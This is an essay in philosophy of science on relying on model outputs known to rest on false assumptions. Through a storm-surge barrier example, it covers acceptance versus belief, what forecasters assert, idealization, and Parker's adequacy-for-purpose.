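# Relying on a model's outputs for decisions without asserting that it is accurate

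## The problem of acting on a model known to be wrong

A person relies on a model without asserting that it is accurate when they use its outputs to make decisions while believing that some of its assumptions are false. Weather services, health ministries and engineers do this every day. They leave out some details, approximate others and occasionally add things that do not exist, because a complete model would be impossible to build or too slow to run. Philosophers of science, statisticians and decision theorists have asked what such people believe about their models and whether it is rational to act on them.

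A coastal city, for example, might have a movable flood barrier. With the barrier open, the streets flood when the sea rises more than 110 centimetres above its average level. Closing it prevents this but also shuts the port, which costs the city about 1 million euros a night. A flood costs about 20 million. The gates take hours to close, so the duty officer has to decide in the afternoon whether to close them for a storm expected after midnight. She has a storm-surge model, a program that calculates how far wind and air pressure will raise the sea. For tonight it predicts a peak of 100 centimetres and gives a probability of 0.10 that the water will pass 110. Everyone in the control room, including the people who wrote the program, knows that it treats the sea floor as smoother than it is and the wind as uniform across grid squares several kilometres wide.

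The city is invented, but Venice has faced a similar decision. On 8 December 2020 its new floodgates, still in their test phase, stayed open during a storm that put most of Venice under water. The operators were to raise them only for a forecast above 130 centimetres, and a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2020) put the forecast of the preceding days at up to 120. The peak was 138 centimetres according to CNN and 144 according to Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* (2021). The Eos article puts the forecasters' error at only about 5 centimetres, so it and Reuters may be referring to different forecasts. The sea floor is a difficulty in Venice too, because tides and dredging keep reshaping the lagoon bed. People there also disagree about which mistakes to avoid. The port wants few closures, while shopkeepers fear that the operators will fail to close the gates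 when needed.

### Terms

A model is a structure, a set of equations or a trained program that someone uses to reason about something else, called its target. For the officer, the target is tonight's sea at the harbour mouth. A thing becomes a model only when someone uses it as one. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, point out that the solar system existed for billions of years before Niels Bohr used it as a model of the atom. An output is what the model returns for a given input, here a height and a probability.

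An idealization, such as the smooth sea floor, is an assumption that modellers make although they know it is false of the target. Idealizations are not in themselves mistakes, as Winsberg and Harvard illustrate with the familiar comparison to a subway map. Nobody complains that the orange line is not really orange, but a passenger would rightly complain if the map showed two separate stations as a single dot, because she would plan a change of trains that she cannot make.

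A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters, or adjustable numbers, makes it true of its target. This is a more serious problem than having the wrong settings. If the surge program's value for wind drag on water were too low, someone could correct it. But no change to this or any other parameter would add the ridges and channels missing from the program's smooth floor.

In decision theory, a credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by the credence that it will follow. Let *p* be the officer's credence that the water will pass 110 centimetres, and suppose value is measured in money. Closing the barrier costs 1 million whatever happens. Leaving it open has an expected cost of 20 million × *p*, so she should close it if *p* is greater than 0.05. She would close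 it if she adopted the program's 0.10 as her credence, but not if she thought the program overestimated the risk and settled on 0.04. The calculation does not determine how a number from a false model should affect *p*, which is what she most needs to know.

### Three claims that seem to conflict

The difficulty comes from three claims that are each hard to deny.

1. To act on an output, a person must take it to be at least probably right, or near enough to right for the decision at hand.
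2. An output gets its support from the model's assumptions, since the program calculates it from them.
3. Some of those assumptions are false, and the person knows it.

Suppose a colleague tells the officer that the water will peak at 100 centimetres because the sea floor is smooth and the wind is even. The officer knows that the floor is not smooth. The peak could still be 100 centimetres, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but she has lost this reason for believing it. The program's calculation looks like a longer argument from the same premises. She therefore seems to have no grounds for treating its output as probably right, and so no grounds for acting on it. Yet guessing seems a worse way to run a flood barrier than using the forecast. At least one of these claims is wrong or needs rewording.

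### Why a confirmed model does not remove the conflict

Modellers usually defend a forecast by pointing out that their model's outputs for past storms matched the tide gauges. On that basis they call the model verified, validated, or at least confirmed. If it were, the officer could stop worrying about the sea floor.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that calling a model verified means saying that someone has demonstrated its truth, which implies that it is a reliable basis for decisions. But they wrote that people can demonstrate truth only in closed systems such as mathematical proofs, where nothing from outside can interfere. They gave the example of a researcher who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains the next day. It rains, but she is out because her mother has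 died. She made the promise sincerely but had not allowed for everything that could interfere. They drew much of their material from models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those in the dispute over the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

Models of natural systems are open in this way for several reasons. Modellers measure inputs at a few places and on a smaller scale than the model's grid, so they have to guess how the two scales relate. Averaging over a grid square loses the variation within it. The observations also depend on assumptions about the instruments. When a model fails a test, modellers therefore often cannot tell which of the many assumptions caused the failure.

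Success is even harder to interpret. Concluding that a model is true because its outputs match the records, as a true model's would, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Models that work quite differently could have matched the same records, and errors within one model can cancel out. The surge program might raise the peak by letting water run in too easily over its smooth floor, and lower it by averaging away the strongest gusts. In last winter's storms, these two errors could have offset each other almost exactly. The tide-gauge comparison would not reveal this, and a storm with an unusual pattern of gusts would upset the balance.

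Oreskes and colleagues were just as doubtful about a common two-step test, in which hydrologists tune a model on half of the data and then "verify" it on the other half. Typically the model does not fit the second half, and the modellers tune it again, so the second step becomes more tuning. They proposed calling the result "forced empirical adequacy", since the modellers keep adjusting the model to make its outputs fit the observations. They also cited a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with what had happened some years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately.

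They held that a model can still be confirmed by degrees. Each match with observations, especially in new and varied conditions, makes it more probable that the thinking behind the model is sound, but never proves it. They expected the same to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They concluded that the primary value of models is heuristic, meaning that models guide further study. This is sensible advice for a hydrologist with a research budget, but not much use to an officer who must decide by five o'clock. The profession did not settle on this view either. Two years later, Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, still found some authors who called validation essential and others who called it impossible.

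The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that even the word "confirmed" concedes too much. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker objects that on some accounts a model is an object or a structure, and so not the kind of thing that is true or false. If one does read it as a large hypothesis about the target, modellers usually know from the start that the hypothesis is false, and it makes little sense to gather evidence for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, bears her out. For a model M and evidence E,

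P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) / P(E).

Someone who is certain that M is false has P(M) = 0, and that credence stays at zero however many storms the program gets right.

Parker also has a practical worry, which is that people who think of a model as confirmed tend to trust it in general, including for outputs its record does not cover. If a surge program has done well on slow winter storms from the south-east, they may also trust it for a fast autumn storm from the north. She had made the central point a decade earlier in a reply to Elisabeth Lloyd, who held that many kinds of fit with observation help confirm climate models. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, Parker (2009) answered that such fit might confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than the model itself.

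Reinterpreting the probabilities does not remove the problem. Statisticians assign probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false, and Vassend's *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) calls the question of what these numbers mean the interpretive problem. It offers two readings, which Niiniluoto's *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022) restates while correcting the technical details. Suppose the city's forecasters compare three surge programs and give one a probability of 0.7. This may express their credence that it is the closest of the three to the truth, or the credence they would have in it on the false supposition that one of the three is true. Both readings make sense of the number, but neither gives the officer what she needs, since the best of the three programs can still be off by half a metre.

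### "All models are wrong"

The statisticians' saying "all models are wrong but some are useful" comes from George Box, and people now quote it mostly as an excuse. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), Box used it as a section heading in an argument for simple models. He wrote that it would be very remarkable if a simple model represented any real system exactly. His example was the law PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box saw no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

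Most of the paper is about what to do next. The investigator analyses the data with a tentative model "as if we believed it", and then criticises the model by looking for patterns in what it failed to fit. Box thought this criticism necessary but not always sufficient, because a fitting procedure picks whatever parameters make the leftover errors look as random as possible, even when the model is wrong, and so can hide the faults that the investigator is looking for. Three years earlier he had written that one should not worry about mice when there are tigers about, and in this paper he similarly wanted investigators to build in protection beforehand against errors that are likely, dangerous and hard to detect.

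Box also showed how to tell harmful errors from harmless ones, at least to a first approximation. The error in a result is roughly the error in the assumption multiplied by the rate at which the result changes with the assumption. Suppose the surge program has the sea floor wrong by 50 centimetres, but each 10 centimetres of depth changes the forecast peak by only 0.2 centimetres. The forecast is then off by 1 centimetre. If the program also has the wind wrong by 2 metres per second, and each metre per second changes the peak by 6 centimetres, that adds an error of 12 centimetres, enough for a flood to follow a forecast of 100 centimetres. The same false assumption can also be harmless in one use and seriously harmful in another. Box's example was the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution. When it is false, the usual tests for comparing averages are barely affected, but Bartlett's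 test, a standard test for comparing variances, can give badly wrong results.

An output can be nearly right even when an assumption behind it is quite wrong, provided the output is not sensitive to that assumption. This partly resolves the problem of acting on a model known to be wrong. But someone has to know how large the errors are and how often they occur, and for a misspecified model the error rates usually come from the model itself.

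Some statisticians dislike the saying. Mark van der Laan dismissed it as "complete nonsense", according to a critic of his in Amstat News (2015). Thaddeus Tarpey reversed it in the title of a talk, *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*. In the abstract, which appears in Gelman (2012), he argues that a model is a means of extracting information from data and that calling it wrong misleads people. That may well be the better way to talk, but it does not help the officer much. The prediction that "the water will peak at 100 centimetres" is either true or false, even if the program itself is neither, and she still needs a reason to rely on it.

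### Three kinds of answer

One kind of answer is that the officer can act on the output by accepting it without believing it. Accepting it means adopting it as a premise for tonight's decision, so she doesn't have to think it is probably right. She still has to explain why she accepts this output rather than the one from last year's program.

Another answer is that she can believe the program is adequate for deciding about the barrier, which is what Parker would have her ask, or that it is reliable across storms of this sort. She can believe either without having a well-founded opinion on whether the program depicts the sea correctly. Suppose that in 38 of the last 40 such storms the peak came within 10 centimetres of the forecast. This record supports tonight's output without relying on the model's assumptions about the sea floor. The claim that an output gets its support from the model's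 assumptions is then false, or at best incomplete.

The officer can also change how she chooses. She can list the peaks she cannot rule out, say from 90 to 120 centimetres, and look for an action whose result she could accept at any of them, instead of weighing results by a probability she distrusts. At worst, closing the barrier costs 1 million and leaving it open costs 20 million. Under this cautious rule, she would close the barrier whether or not 100 centimetres is right.

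These answers are compatible, and in practice people tend to combine them. The officer may accept 100 centimetres as a working figure when she talks to the harbour master, because she believes the program is seldom more than 10 centimetres out in such storms, and then choose the action that does tolerably well from 90 to 110 centimetres and a little beyond. How far beyond she should look depends on the program's record. If all 40 storms came in winter and tonight's is a September storm over warm water, the 38 successes are weaker evidence for tonight's forecast, and she has reason to widen the range before she chooses.

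## Accepting an output without believing it

A defence attorney may feel sure that her client is guilty and still prepare the case on the premise that he is innocent. Dellsén's *Reconstructed Empiricism* uses this example to show that a person can accept a claim without believing it. The duty officer at the flood barrier could accept the surge program's figure of 100 centimetres in the same way. But philosophers mean several things by "accept", and not all of them fit the officer's case.

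### Four notions of acceptance

Much of the debate goes back to *The Scientific Image* (1980), in which Bas van Fraassen considers whether scientists should believe in things that nobody can observe. In his view, called constructive empiricism, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that its claims about observable things are correct. She can stay agnostic about whether electrons exist, but she also commits herself to working with the theory by using it to make predictions and give explanations.

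This is little help to the officer. Van Fraassen wanted to excuse scientists from believing in what they cannot see, but the surge program is wrong about something people can see. It treats the sea floor as smooth, when divers can see and survey boats can measure that it is rough. Someone who knows this cannot believe that the program is right about everything observable.

L. Jonathan Cohen's account, set out in a 1989 article and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), fits her better. For Cohen, to believe that *p* is to be disposed to feel that *p* is true when one considers the matter, whether or not one is willing to act on it. To accept that *p* is to follow a policy of using *p* as a premise in a given context, when deciding how to act and what else to conclude, even if *p* does not feel true. People can decide to accept something, but they mostly do not choose their beliefs.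 Once they accept something, they must also accept whatever they recognise as following from it. If the officer accepts that the water will peak at 100 centimetres, she must accept that a quay 105 centimetres high will stay dry.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), the philosopher of action Michael Bratman argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, even if it is relevant to both. The officer and the harbour master need a single figure to work out which ships can stay at which berths, and 100 centimetres will do. An hour later, when she decides about the gates, she can drop that figure and consider a range.

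Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" most broadly. In *Inquiry* (1984), accepting a claim means treating it as true in some way and ignoring, at least for the moment, the possibility that it is false. Believing, assuming and supposing are all kinds of acceptance in this sense. McKaughan and Elliott (2015), in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, cite more than fifteen authors who contrast belief with acceptance, and complain that these authors use the two words to draw a bewildering variety of distinctions. For someone who relies on a model, the most useful notion is Cohen's, that acceptance is a policy, together with Bratman's point that a person can accept a claim in one context and not in the next.

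### Belief, supposition and pretence

An engineer who designs the barrier's gates treats water as continuous, meaning that it could be divided forever and still be water. Her equations for the pressure on the gates depend on this, though she believes that water consists of molecules. She would be contradicting herself if she believed both, but she has no belief to give up. She assumes continuity only to calculate loads, and would not use it to explain why puddles dry up.

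Acceptance also differs from supposition. At noon the officer supposes that the wind turns to the north, runs the program again and gets 125 centimetres. She doesn't phone the gate crew, because she is only working out what would follow. But when she accepts the output of 100 centimetres, she acts on it, and ships move as a result.

Pretence involves action, but with a different aim from acceptance. In the yearly drill, someone announces that the water has reached 140 centimetres, and the staff log alarms and shout readings to each other. They want to behave as they would in a flood, and nobody uses the 140 to decide anything about the real sea. The officer who accepts 100 centimetres wants the ships in the right berths and does not care what her behaviour looks like. Bratman likewise denied that acceptance in a context is mere supposition or mere pretence.

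### The argument that acceptance is belief

Several philosophers have denied that there is any difference between acceptance and belief. Simon Blackburn made the point in 1984 and Sam Mitchell argued for it in 1988. Horwich (1991), in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment*, held that believing a theory does not genuinely differ from being disposed to use it to make predictions, design experiments and so on. In a simplified form the argument is:

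1. To believe *p* is to have a disposition to use *p* in one's reasoning and action.
2. To accept *p* is to have a disposition to use *p* in one's reasoning and action.
3. So to accept *p* is to believe *p*.

If this is right, van Fraassen's advice to accept theories without believing them is incoherent. It would also mean that the officer believes the water will peak at 100 centimetres as soon as she uses that figure to decide the berths, even if she tells herself otherwise. Paul Teller (2001) drew the reverse conclusion, that what van Fraassen calls belief is really only acceptance.

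The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. Maher (1990), in *Acceptance without Belief*, in effect rejected the first. He pointed out that van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, or credence, and argued that someone can accept a theory without having a high credence in it. For example, the officer's credence in her working figure, a peak of 100 centimetres to the nearest centimetre, may well be below 0.1. It is still the best single figure to give the harbour master if every other figure is less probable. Maher thought that van Fraassen himself had asked for too much, since acceptance does not even require a high credence that the theory is empirically adequate.

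The second premise is weak because it leaves out the context. Suppose the officer's brother, who keeps a carpet shop in the lowest street, rings to ask whether he should carry his stock upstairs. If she believed the water would peak at 100 centimetres, she would tell him not to bother, but she tells him to start carrying. She was willing to use the figure for decisions about berths, but not for advising her brother.

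Dellsén makes a similar point with two imaginary biologists. Alyssa is deeply religious. She uses Darwin's theory of natural selection in her predictions and explanations at work, but cannot bring herself to believe any of it, even its claims about what people can observe. Bertie does the same work but believes that the theory is empirically adequate. Outside the laboratory, Bertie will tend to say that the theory predicts observable things correctly, and Alyssa will not. So even if a belief is only a set of dispositions, Bertie has a belief that Alyssa lacks. Dellsén adds that acceptance is a policy, which people can adopt at will, as they might decide to exercise three times a week, but that making oneself believe something is much harder and may be impossible.

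A defender of Horwich could reply that we should count a person's dispositions across all contexts. Someone who would rely on a theory everywhere and for every purpose seems to differ from a believer only in lacking a feeling or a high credence. This reply has some force against van Fraassen, whose scientists rely on a theory throughout their work, but much less against the example of the officer, who relies on 100 centimetres for one conversation.

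Even if people can accept an output without believing it, they may not often do so. Jones (2003), in *Is scientific theory-commitment doxastic or practical?*, presented empirical evidence that scientists committed to their theories believe them and don't just act in accordance with them. This finding does not carry over directly to a program that everyone knows is wrong about the sea floor, because scientists may well think their theories are true. But an officer who has relied on the same program as a matter of policy for ten winters could easily come to believe its outputs without noticing.

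### When the stakes rise

She can find out by asking herself what she would do if more depended on the figure. McKaughan and Elliott borrow an example from Keith Frankish (2004), in which a man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse to rely on the gun's being unloaded while still believing that it is. His refusal doesn't show that he never believed it, because before the offer he would sincerely have told a visitor that the gun was unloaded, and he has learned nothing new about the gun since.

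The same thing can happen at the barrier. Suppose the officer's credence that the water will pass 110 centimetres is 0.04. Leaving the gates open then has an expected cost of 800,000 euros, less than the cost of closing them, so she leaves them open and tells callers that the streets will stay dry. Then she hears that a hospital has moved patients and equipment into a ground-floor ward, which raises the cost of a flood from 20 million euros to 100 million. The expected cost of leaving the gates open is now 4 million, so she closes them. Her credence is still 0.04, because the hospital's move is no evidence about the sea, but she can no longer take it as given that the streets will stay dry.

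High stakes can also lead people to accept something they have little reason to believe. McKaughan and Elliott mention a rescue team deciding whether to keep searching for workers trapped in a collapsed mine. The team may accept that the workers are alive, without good reason to believe it, because the consequences of wrongly giving up would be so serious.

In principle, the officer's credence and the stakes determine her decision, so a strict Bayesian might say that acceptance has no role in it. But nobody calculates with every possibility, and the officer has already left out a failure of the gate motors and a ship stuck across the entrance. She accepts that these will not happen, and what she accepts determines which calculation she makes.

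Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that they should state its probability and leave accepting it to others. Daniel Steel, whose argument McKaughan and Elliott summarise, answers that people can accept a probability too. Bayesians object that an accepted probability is redundant if it matches the person's credence and deceptive if it does not. Steel replies that credences are often vague or incomplete, and that people sometimes recognise their own as unreasonable. For example, an officer who lived through a flood as a child may feel that disaster is likely whenever the wind rises. She knows that this feeling is a poor guide, and could reasonably accept a lower probability for tonight's decision.

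### What a report asserts

The person who makes the decision often hears about the output from someone else. Suppose a forecaster's model gives 2.1 metres for tonight's surge. If he tells the mayor "the surge will reach 2.1 metres", he is making a claim about the sea, which is false if the surge stops at 1.7. If he tells her "the model gives 2.1 metres", he is making a claim about the program, which anyone can check on the screen and which remains true whatever the surge does. If he tells her "plan for 2.1 metres", he is giving advice, which is neither true nor false. It may be good advice even if he expects 1.8 metres and has added a safety margin.

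A puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore helps to separate these reports. Someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" does not contradict himself, since it could be raining without his believing it. Yet he cannot sensibly assert it, and the usual explanation is that a person who asserts something presents himself as believing it. If the forecaster says "the surge will reach 2.1 metres, but I don't believe it will", he will confuse the mayor. He can sensibly say "the model gives 2.1 metres, but I don't believe the surge will reach that" or "plan for 2.1 metres, though I don't believe it will get that high", because in neither case does he assert that the surge will reach 2.1 metres.

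The same test counts against the argument that acceptance is belief. "For tonight's planning I accept that the surge will reach 2.1 metres, but I don't believe it" makes sense. If accepting were believing, it should sound as absurd as Moore's sentence. But this is only evidence about how people use the words, and Horwich could say that speakers are wrong about their own state of mind.

People tend to confuse the three reports in conversation. If the mayor asks how high the water will get and the forecaster answers that the model gives 2.1 metres, she will naturally take this as his opinion about the sea, because she has no interest in the program. Whether he then owes her a warning is a question about his duties, which is separate from what he asserted.

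Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must believe what he asserts. Dang and Bright (2021) survey the proposals in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Timothy Williamson holds that people must assert only what they know, while Kent Bach requires only that they believe it. Jennifer Lackey allows people to assert something they do not believe if they assert it because it is reasonable to believe. By her rule, a forecaster with an irrational distrust of computers could properly tell the mayor that the surge will reach 2.1 metres, if the evidence made this reasonable to believe. Cohen similarly asks in his book whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors believe or what they accept. If a judge tells a juror to disregard the defendant's earlier convictions, which she has read about in the newspaper, she may vote to acquit him even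 though she is sure he is guilty.

Dang and Bright argue that none of these rules suits the conclusions that scientists publish for one another. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. In papers and letters from 1907 to 1912, Bragg maintained that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative particle bound together. An experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals in 1912 showed that his theory was false. According to Dang and Bright, Bragg also knew that the total evidence was against him, including scattering experiments by his rival Charles Barkla. In a 1910 letter to Arnold Sommerfeld, he called his theory only the best model anyone could devise at present. Physicists nevertheless took it seriously, and it led to a good deal of research.

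Bragg's letter is weaker evidence than Dang and Bright suggest, since he could have believed the theory fairly firmly and still written that he did not want to be dogmatic. Their general argument does not depend on him, however. Different groups have to pursue different ideas, and many of those ideas will be false. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays and Barkla with low-energy ones, and physicists learned that this difference mattered because the two men published conflicting conclusions. Scientists who know how often such results turn out wrong should be only modestly confident in their own. A rule that let them publish only what they believed would reward those who did not know this or thought themselves exceptions. Dang and Bright propose instead that a conclusion should be one its author would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the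 literature her field expects her to have read.

A modeller could therefore publish the conclusion that surges in her bay will rise by 20 centimetres even if she doesn't believe it. But Dang and Bright explicitly exclude statements to policy-makers and the public, which they think should meet a different standard. Other modellers know that a published conclusion is an invitation to test it, while the mayor, who has no model of her own and a few hours to decide, will take it as something to act on.

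### Useful falsehoods or true beliefs

So far the officer has accepted something that she does not believe. Some philosophers think that she has no need to, because there is something true nearby that she can believe. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, approach the matter through three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A claim must be true to be acceptable as part of our knowledge and understanding. They call this veritism.
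2. People have to take the claims of science literally.
3. Much of science is false when taken literally and is acceptable all the same.

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin replaces belief with acceptance, a willingness to use a claim as a premise or a basis for action when one's aims are cognitive. She also replaces assertion with profession, in which a speaker offers others a claim as a premise for some purpose without vouching for its truth. She counts many good models as "felicitous falsehoods", representations whose inaccuracy does not prevent them from serving their purpose.

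In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) makes the stronger claim that a model's inaccuracy often helps. She gives the example of a stream of water breaking into drops as it falls from a tap. Just before it breaks, the stream is so much longer than it is wide that a modeller can treat it as a line. She can also ignore gravity. These simplifications reduce equations that nobody can solve to a one-dimensional problem, and they show why different liquids take the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that even someone who could solve the full equations for water, oil and mercury might miss this similarity, because the details of each liquid would hide it. The simple model's success is also informative. If the ideal gas law gives the right pressure without allowing for the attraction between molecules, that attraction hardly matters there.

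Elgin's examples mostly concern understanding why something happens, which is different from predicting how much of it will happen tonight. A very simple model might show why surges pile up at the narrow end of a bay and still underpredict a particular peak by 30 centimetres. Elgin insists that a model suited to one purpose may mislead when used for another.

Frigg and Nguyen keep veritism and give up the second claim. They hold that a model represents its target through a key, a rule that translates features of the model into features that the user ascribes to the target. On one world map, Chicago and London are about 40 centimetres apart. The map's scale is 1 millimetre to 10 miles, so the user concludes that the cities are about 4,000 miles apart, not 40 centimetres. The warning on a car's wing mirror that objects are closer than they appear is also a key. Engineers who drag a model ship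 through a tank need a more complicated key, because water resistance is not proportional to size.

Frigg and Nguyen treat idealizations in the same way. Biologists use the Hardy-Weinberg model to predict the proportions of genetic types in the next generation. If a gene has two variants, A and a, in proportions *p* and *q*, the model's proportions for the types AA, Aa and aa are *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, these are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The model assumes an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance. Elgin regards this assumption as a useful falsehood. For Frigg and Nguyen, a biologist who applies the model to a large herd of deer ascribes to the herd a size large enough for chance to make little difference, not an infinite size, and expects proportions near 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. She can believe both claims, and both may be true.

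On this view, the engineer at the barrier believes that molecules are too small to affect the load on a gate, and she does not have to accept that water is continuous. The officer can take the program's smooth floor to mean that the floor's roughness changes the peak by no more than a centimetre, and its output of 100 centimetres to mean that the peak will lie between 90 and 110. If she believes the second claim, she can act on a belief about the sea that is either true or false.

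Users might choose the key only after the storm. If the water reaches 118 centimetres, someone could say that 100 had meant "somewhere between 80 and 120". If users could do this, no output would ever be wrong, so they have to settle the key before the storm and have evidence for it. Frigg and Nguyen recognise that finding a key can take a thorough study, as it does with the model ship. They also note that scientists seldom write their keys down and that students learn them on the job, so a newcomer to the control room may read the 100 literally.

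Not every idealization has a true reading of this kind. Suppose that assuming an even wind within each grid square puts the peak off by 12 centimetres. Then the claim that variations in the wind make no practical difference is false, and reading the model non-literally in this way does not make it true. Elgin would have no reason to call the assumption felicitous for this purpose either. The two sides would therefore often approve of the same models and look for the same evidence that a given inaccuracy does not matter for the use at hand. They disagree about whether to describe the user as accepting a falsehood or believing a truth. Frigg and Nguyen prefer the second description, partly because it requires less revision of the rest of philosophy, but they admit that their arguments are not decisive. Their version has a practical advantage for an officer, because under it she has to state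 the claim about the sea that she is relying on.

### When acceptance is justified

Cohen's definition of accepting an output does not cover when a person should accept one. If the officer adopted a policy of using last year's program, or her horoscope, she would be accepting its output in the same sense. Alyssa accepts a theory while believing none of it, so acceptance does not even require a person to think well of what she accepts.

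Dellsén proposes filling the gap with a rule about evidence. A realist would say that scientists should accept a theory only if the available evidence supports its truth. Dellsén's empiricist, whose position is a more modest version of van Fraassen's, requires only evidence that the theory is empirically adequate. A still weaker rule requires evidence that the theory is correct about everything people have observed so far. In Dellsén's view, moral or practical considerations can outweigh such requirements in a particular case, much as a threat to a friend's life could be a good reason to break the rules of chess.

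Dellsén wrote these rules for scientists who rely on a theory for all scientific purposes, which he notes may be rare because most theories contain idealizations. The surge program fails all three because its assumptions are not true, it is wrong about an observable sea floor, and it leaves out ridges that surveyors have already measured. An officer who applied any of these rules to the whole program could never use it, however well it had forecast the last 40 storms. Dellsén allows that people can accept a theory for only some purposes. For example, they can use Newtonian mechanics for basic calculations but not for a star's parallax. He leaves the rules for such partial acceptance to others. A rule for the officer would have to cover the height of the water at this harbour and the accuracy her decision requires, and cover the sea floor only if it affects the peak.

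## Adequacy for purpose

Parker thinks the officer should ask whether she can use the surge program for a particular job. On this view, people evaluate a model by finding out which purposes it is adequate for. Scientists had talked this way since at least the 1970s but had said little about what they meant, so Parker set out to define adequacy for purpose.

A purpose, in this sense, is a goal. Some goals are practical, such as keeping the streets dry at a reasonable cost. A model usually contributes to a practical goal through a smaller goal that concerns knowledge, in this case predicting whether the water will pass 110 centimetres. A goal can also include conditions on how someone reaches it. If the officer wanted her prediction to be right for roughly the right reasons, a program that was right only because two errors cancelled would be inadequate. She therefore has to specify her goal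 more precisely than "a good surge forecast" before she can evaluate the program.

### Two definitions

Parker's first definition concerns a single use. A tool M is adequate for a purpose P in an instance of use I exactly when "using M in instance I results in the achievement of purpose P". If the officer runs the program tonight and correctly concludes that the water will stay below 110 centimetres, the program is adequate tonight for predicting whether the water will pass that level, even if she would have been wrong on most other nights. Parker's example is a climate scientist who uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. If she correctly concludes that they did, the model was adequate on that occasion, though she might often reach wrong conclusions when using it to explain other changes in the climate.

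Under the second definition, M is adequate for P in uses of type C if and only if P is "very likely to be achieved" in such uses. The type specifies who uses the model, how, and in what range of circumstances. Parker's example is also a storm-surge model, which forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this if they would very likely be right whenever they ran it in their usual way, in a climate like today's and without a power cut. A model can be adequate in this sense before anyone has used it, because the definition concerns what would happen if people did.

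Parker does not set a probability for "very likely", and thinks the threshold can depend on how important the goal is. A storm surge program could therefore stop being adequate if the city moved hospital patients into a low-lying building, even though neither the program nor the sea had changed.

The second definition is more useful to the officer. In the afternoon, nobody knows whether the program is adequate for tonight in the first sense, and by the time the tide gauge shows the answer, it is too late to close the gates. But she can have evidence of how the program performs in storms of this type. Luck is also less of a worry, because a lucky guess can make a program adequate for one night but is unlikely to make it adequate for every storm in ten winters.

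Parker also defines fitness for purpose, which comes in degrees. One first ranks the possible achievements, from the least that is acceptable to the most that anyone wants. For the surge program, these might be predicting the peak to within 20 centimetres, then 10, then 5. The higher the achievement a program is adequate for, the fitter it is. If last year's program almost always came within 20 centimetres and the new one almost always comes within 10, the new one is fitter. This holds even if different people used the two programs in different ways, as long as the ranking is the same for both.

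### The problem space

According to Parker, an adequate model has to suit a target, a user, a method, the circumstances and a goal all at once. She calls these the dimensions of a problem space, and the model has to be a solution within it. Philosophers have written mostly about how models relate to their targets, but that relation only partly determines whether someone succeeds with a model.

At the barrier, the target is the height of the sea at the harbour mouth, so a program that is accurate only for the open sea is inadequate. The user is the duty officer. The program gives heights above average sea level, and a stand-in who read them as heights above the lowest tide would draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfect forecast. The method is to run the program in the afternoon with the weather service's latest wind forecast. The circumstances include the kind of storm, a working power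 supply and the hours the gates take to close. The goal is to predict, while there is still time to act, whether the water will pass 110 centimetres, so even a flawless program would be inadequate if it took twelve hours to run.

How a model should represent its target can depend on the other elements. Parker mentions a model with an idealization that amplifies common errors in the starting data. The same model might predict well if its users estimated the starting data in another way. An idealization can also offset errors in the data. Suppose that each metre per second of wind raises the water by 5 centimetres, but the surge program uses 6, and the weather service forecasts winds that are 3 metres per second too weak. A wind of 18 metres per second raises the water by 90 centimetres. The program multiplies the forecast wind of 15 by 6 and also gets 90. The next year the weather service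 corrects its forecasts. The program now multiplies 18 by 6 and gets 108, and if the tide adds another 10 centimetres, it forecasts a peak of 118 instead of 100. The officer closes the barrier unnecessarily. The program is no longer adequate, although neither it nor the sea's response to wind has changed.

Parker's main real-world example is a model that Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods, droughts and their effects, and fast enough for people to try many policies within a five-year programme. Haasnoot and colleagues also praised it for being transparent and easy to adapt, because they wanted to explore the options with the people affected. A more detailed model might have represented the delta better but been less useful to them.

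### Evidence of adequacy

Sometimes the way a model is built is enough to rule it out for a purpose. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal motion. Researchers don't need to test this model to know that it can't show how the ocean's motion will change as greenhouse gases increase. Evidence in a model's favour is usually weaker. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, researchers have some reason to expect that testing a drug on it will show whether the drug works in people.

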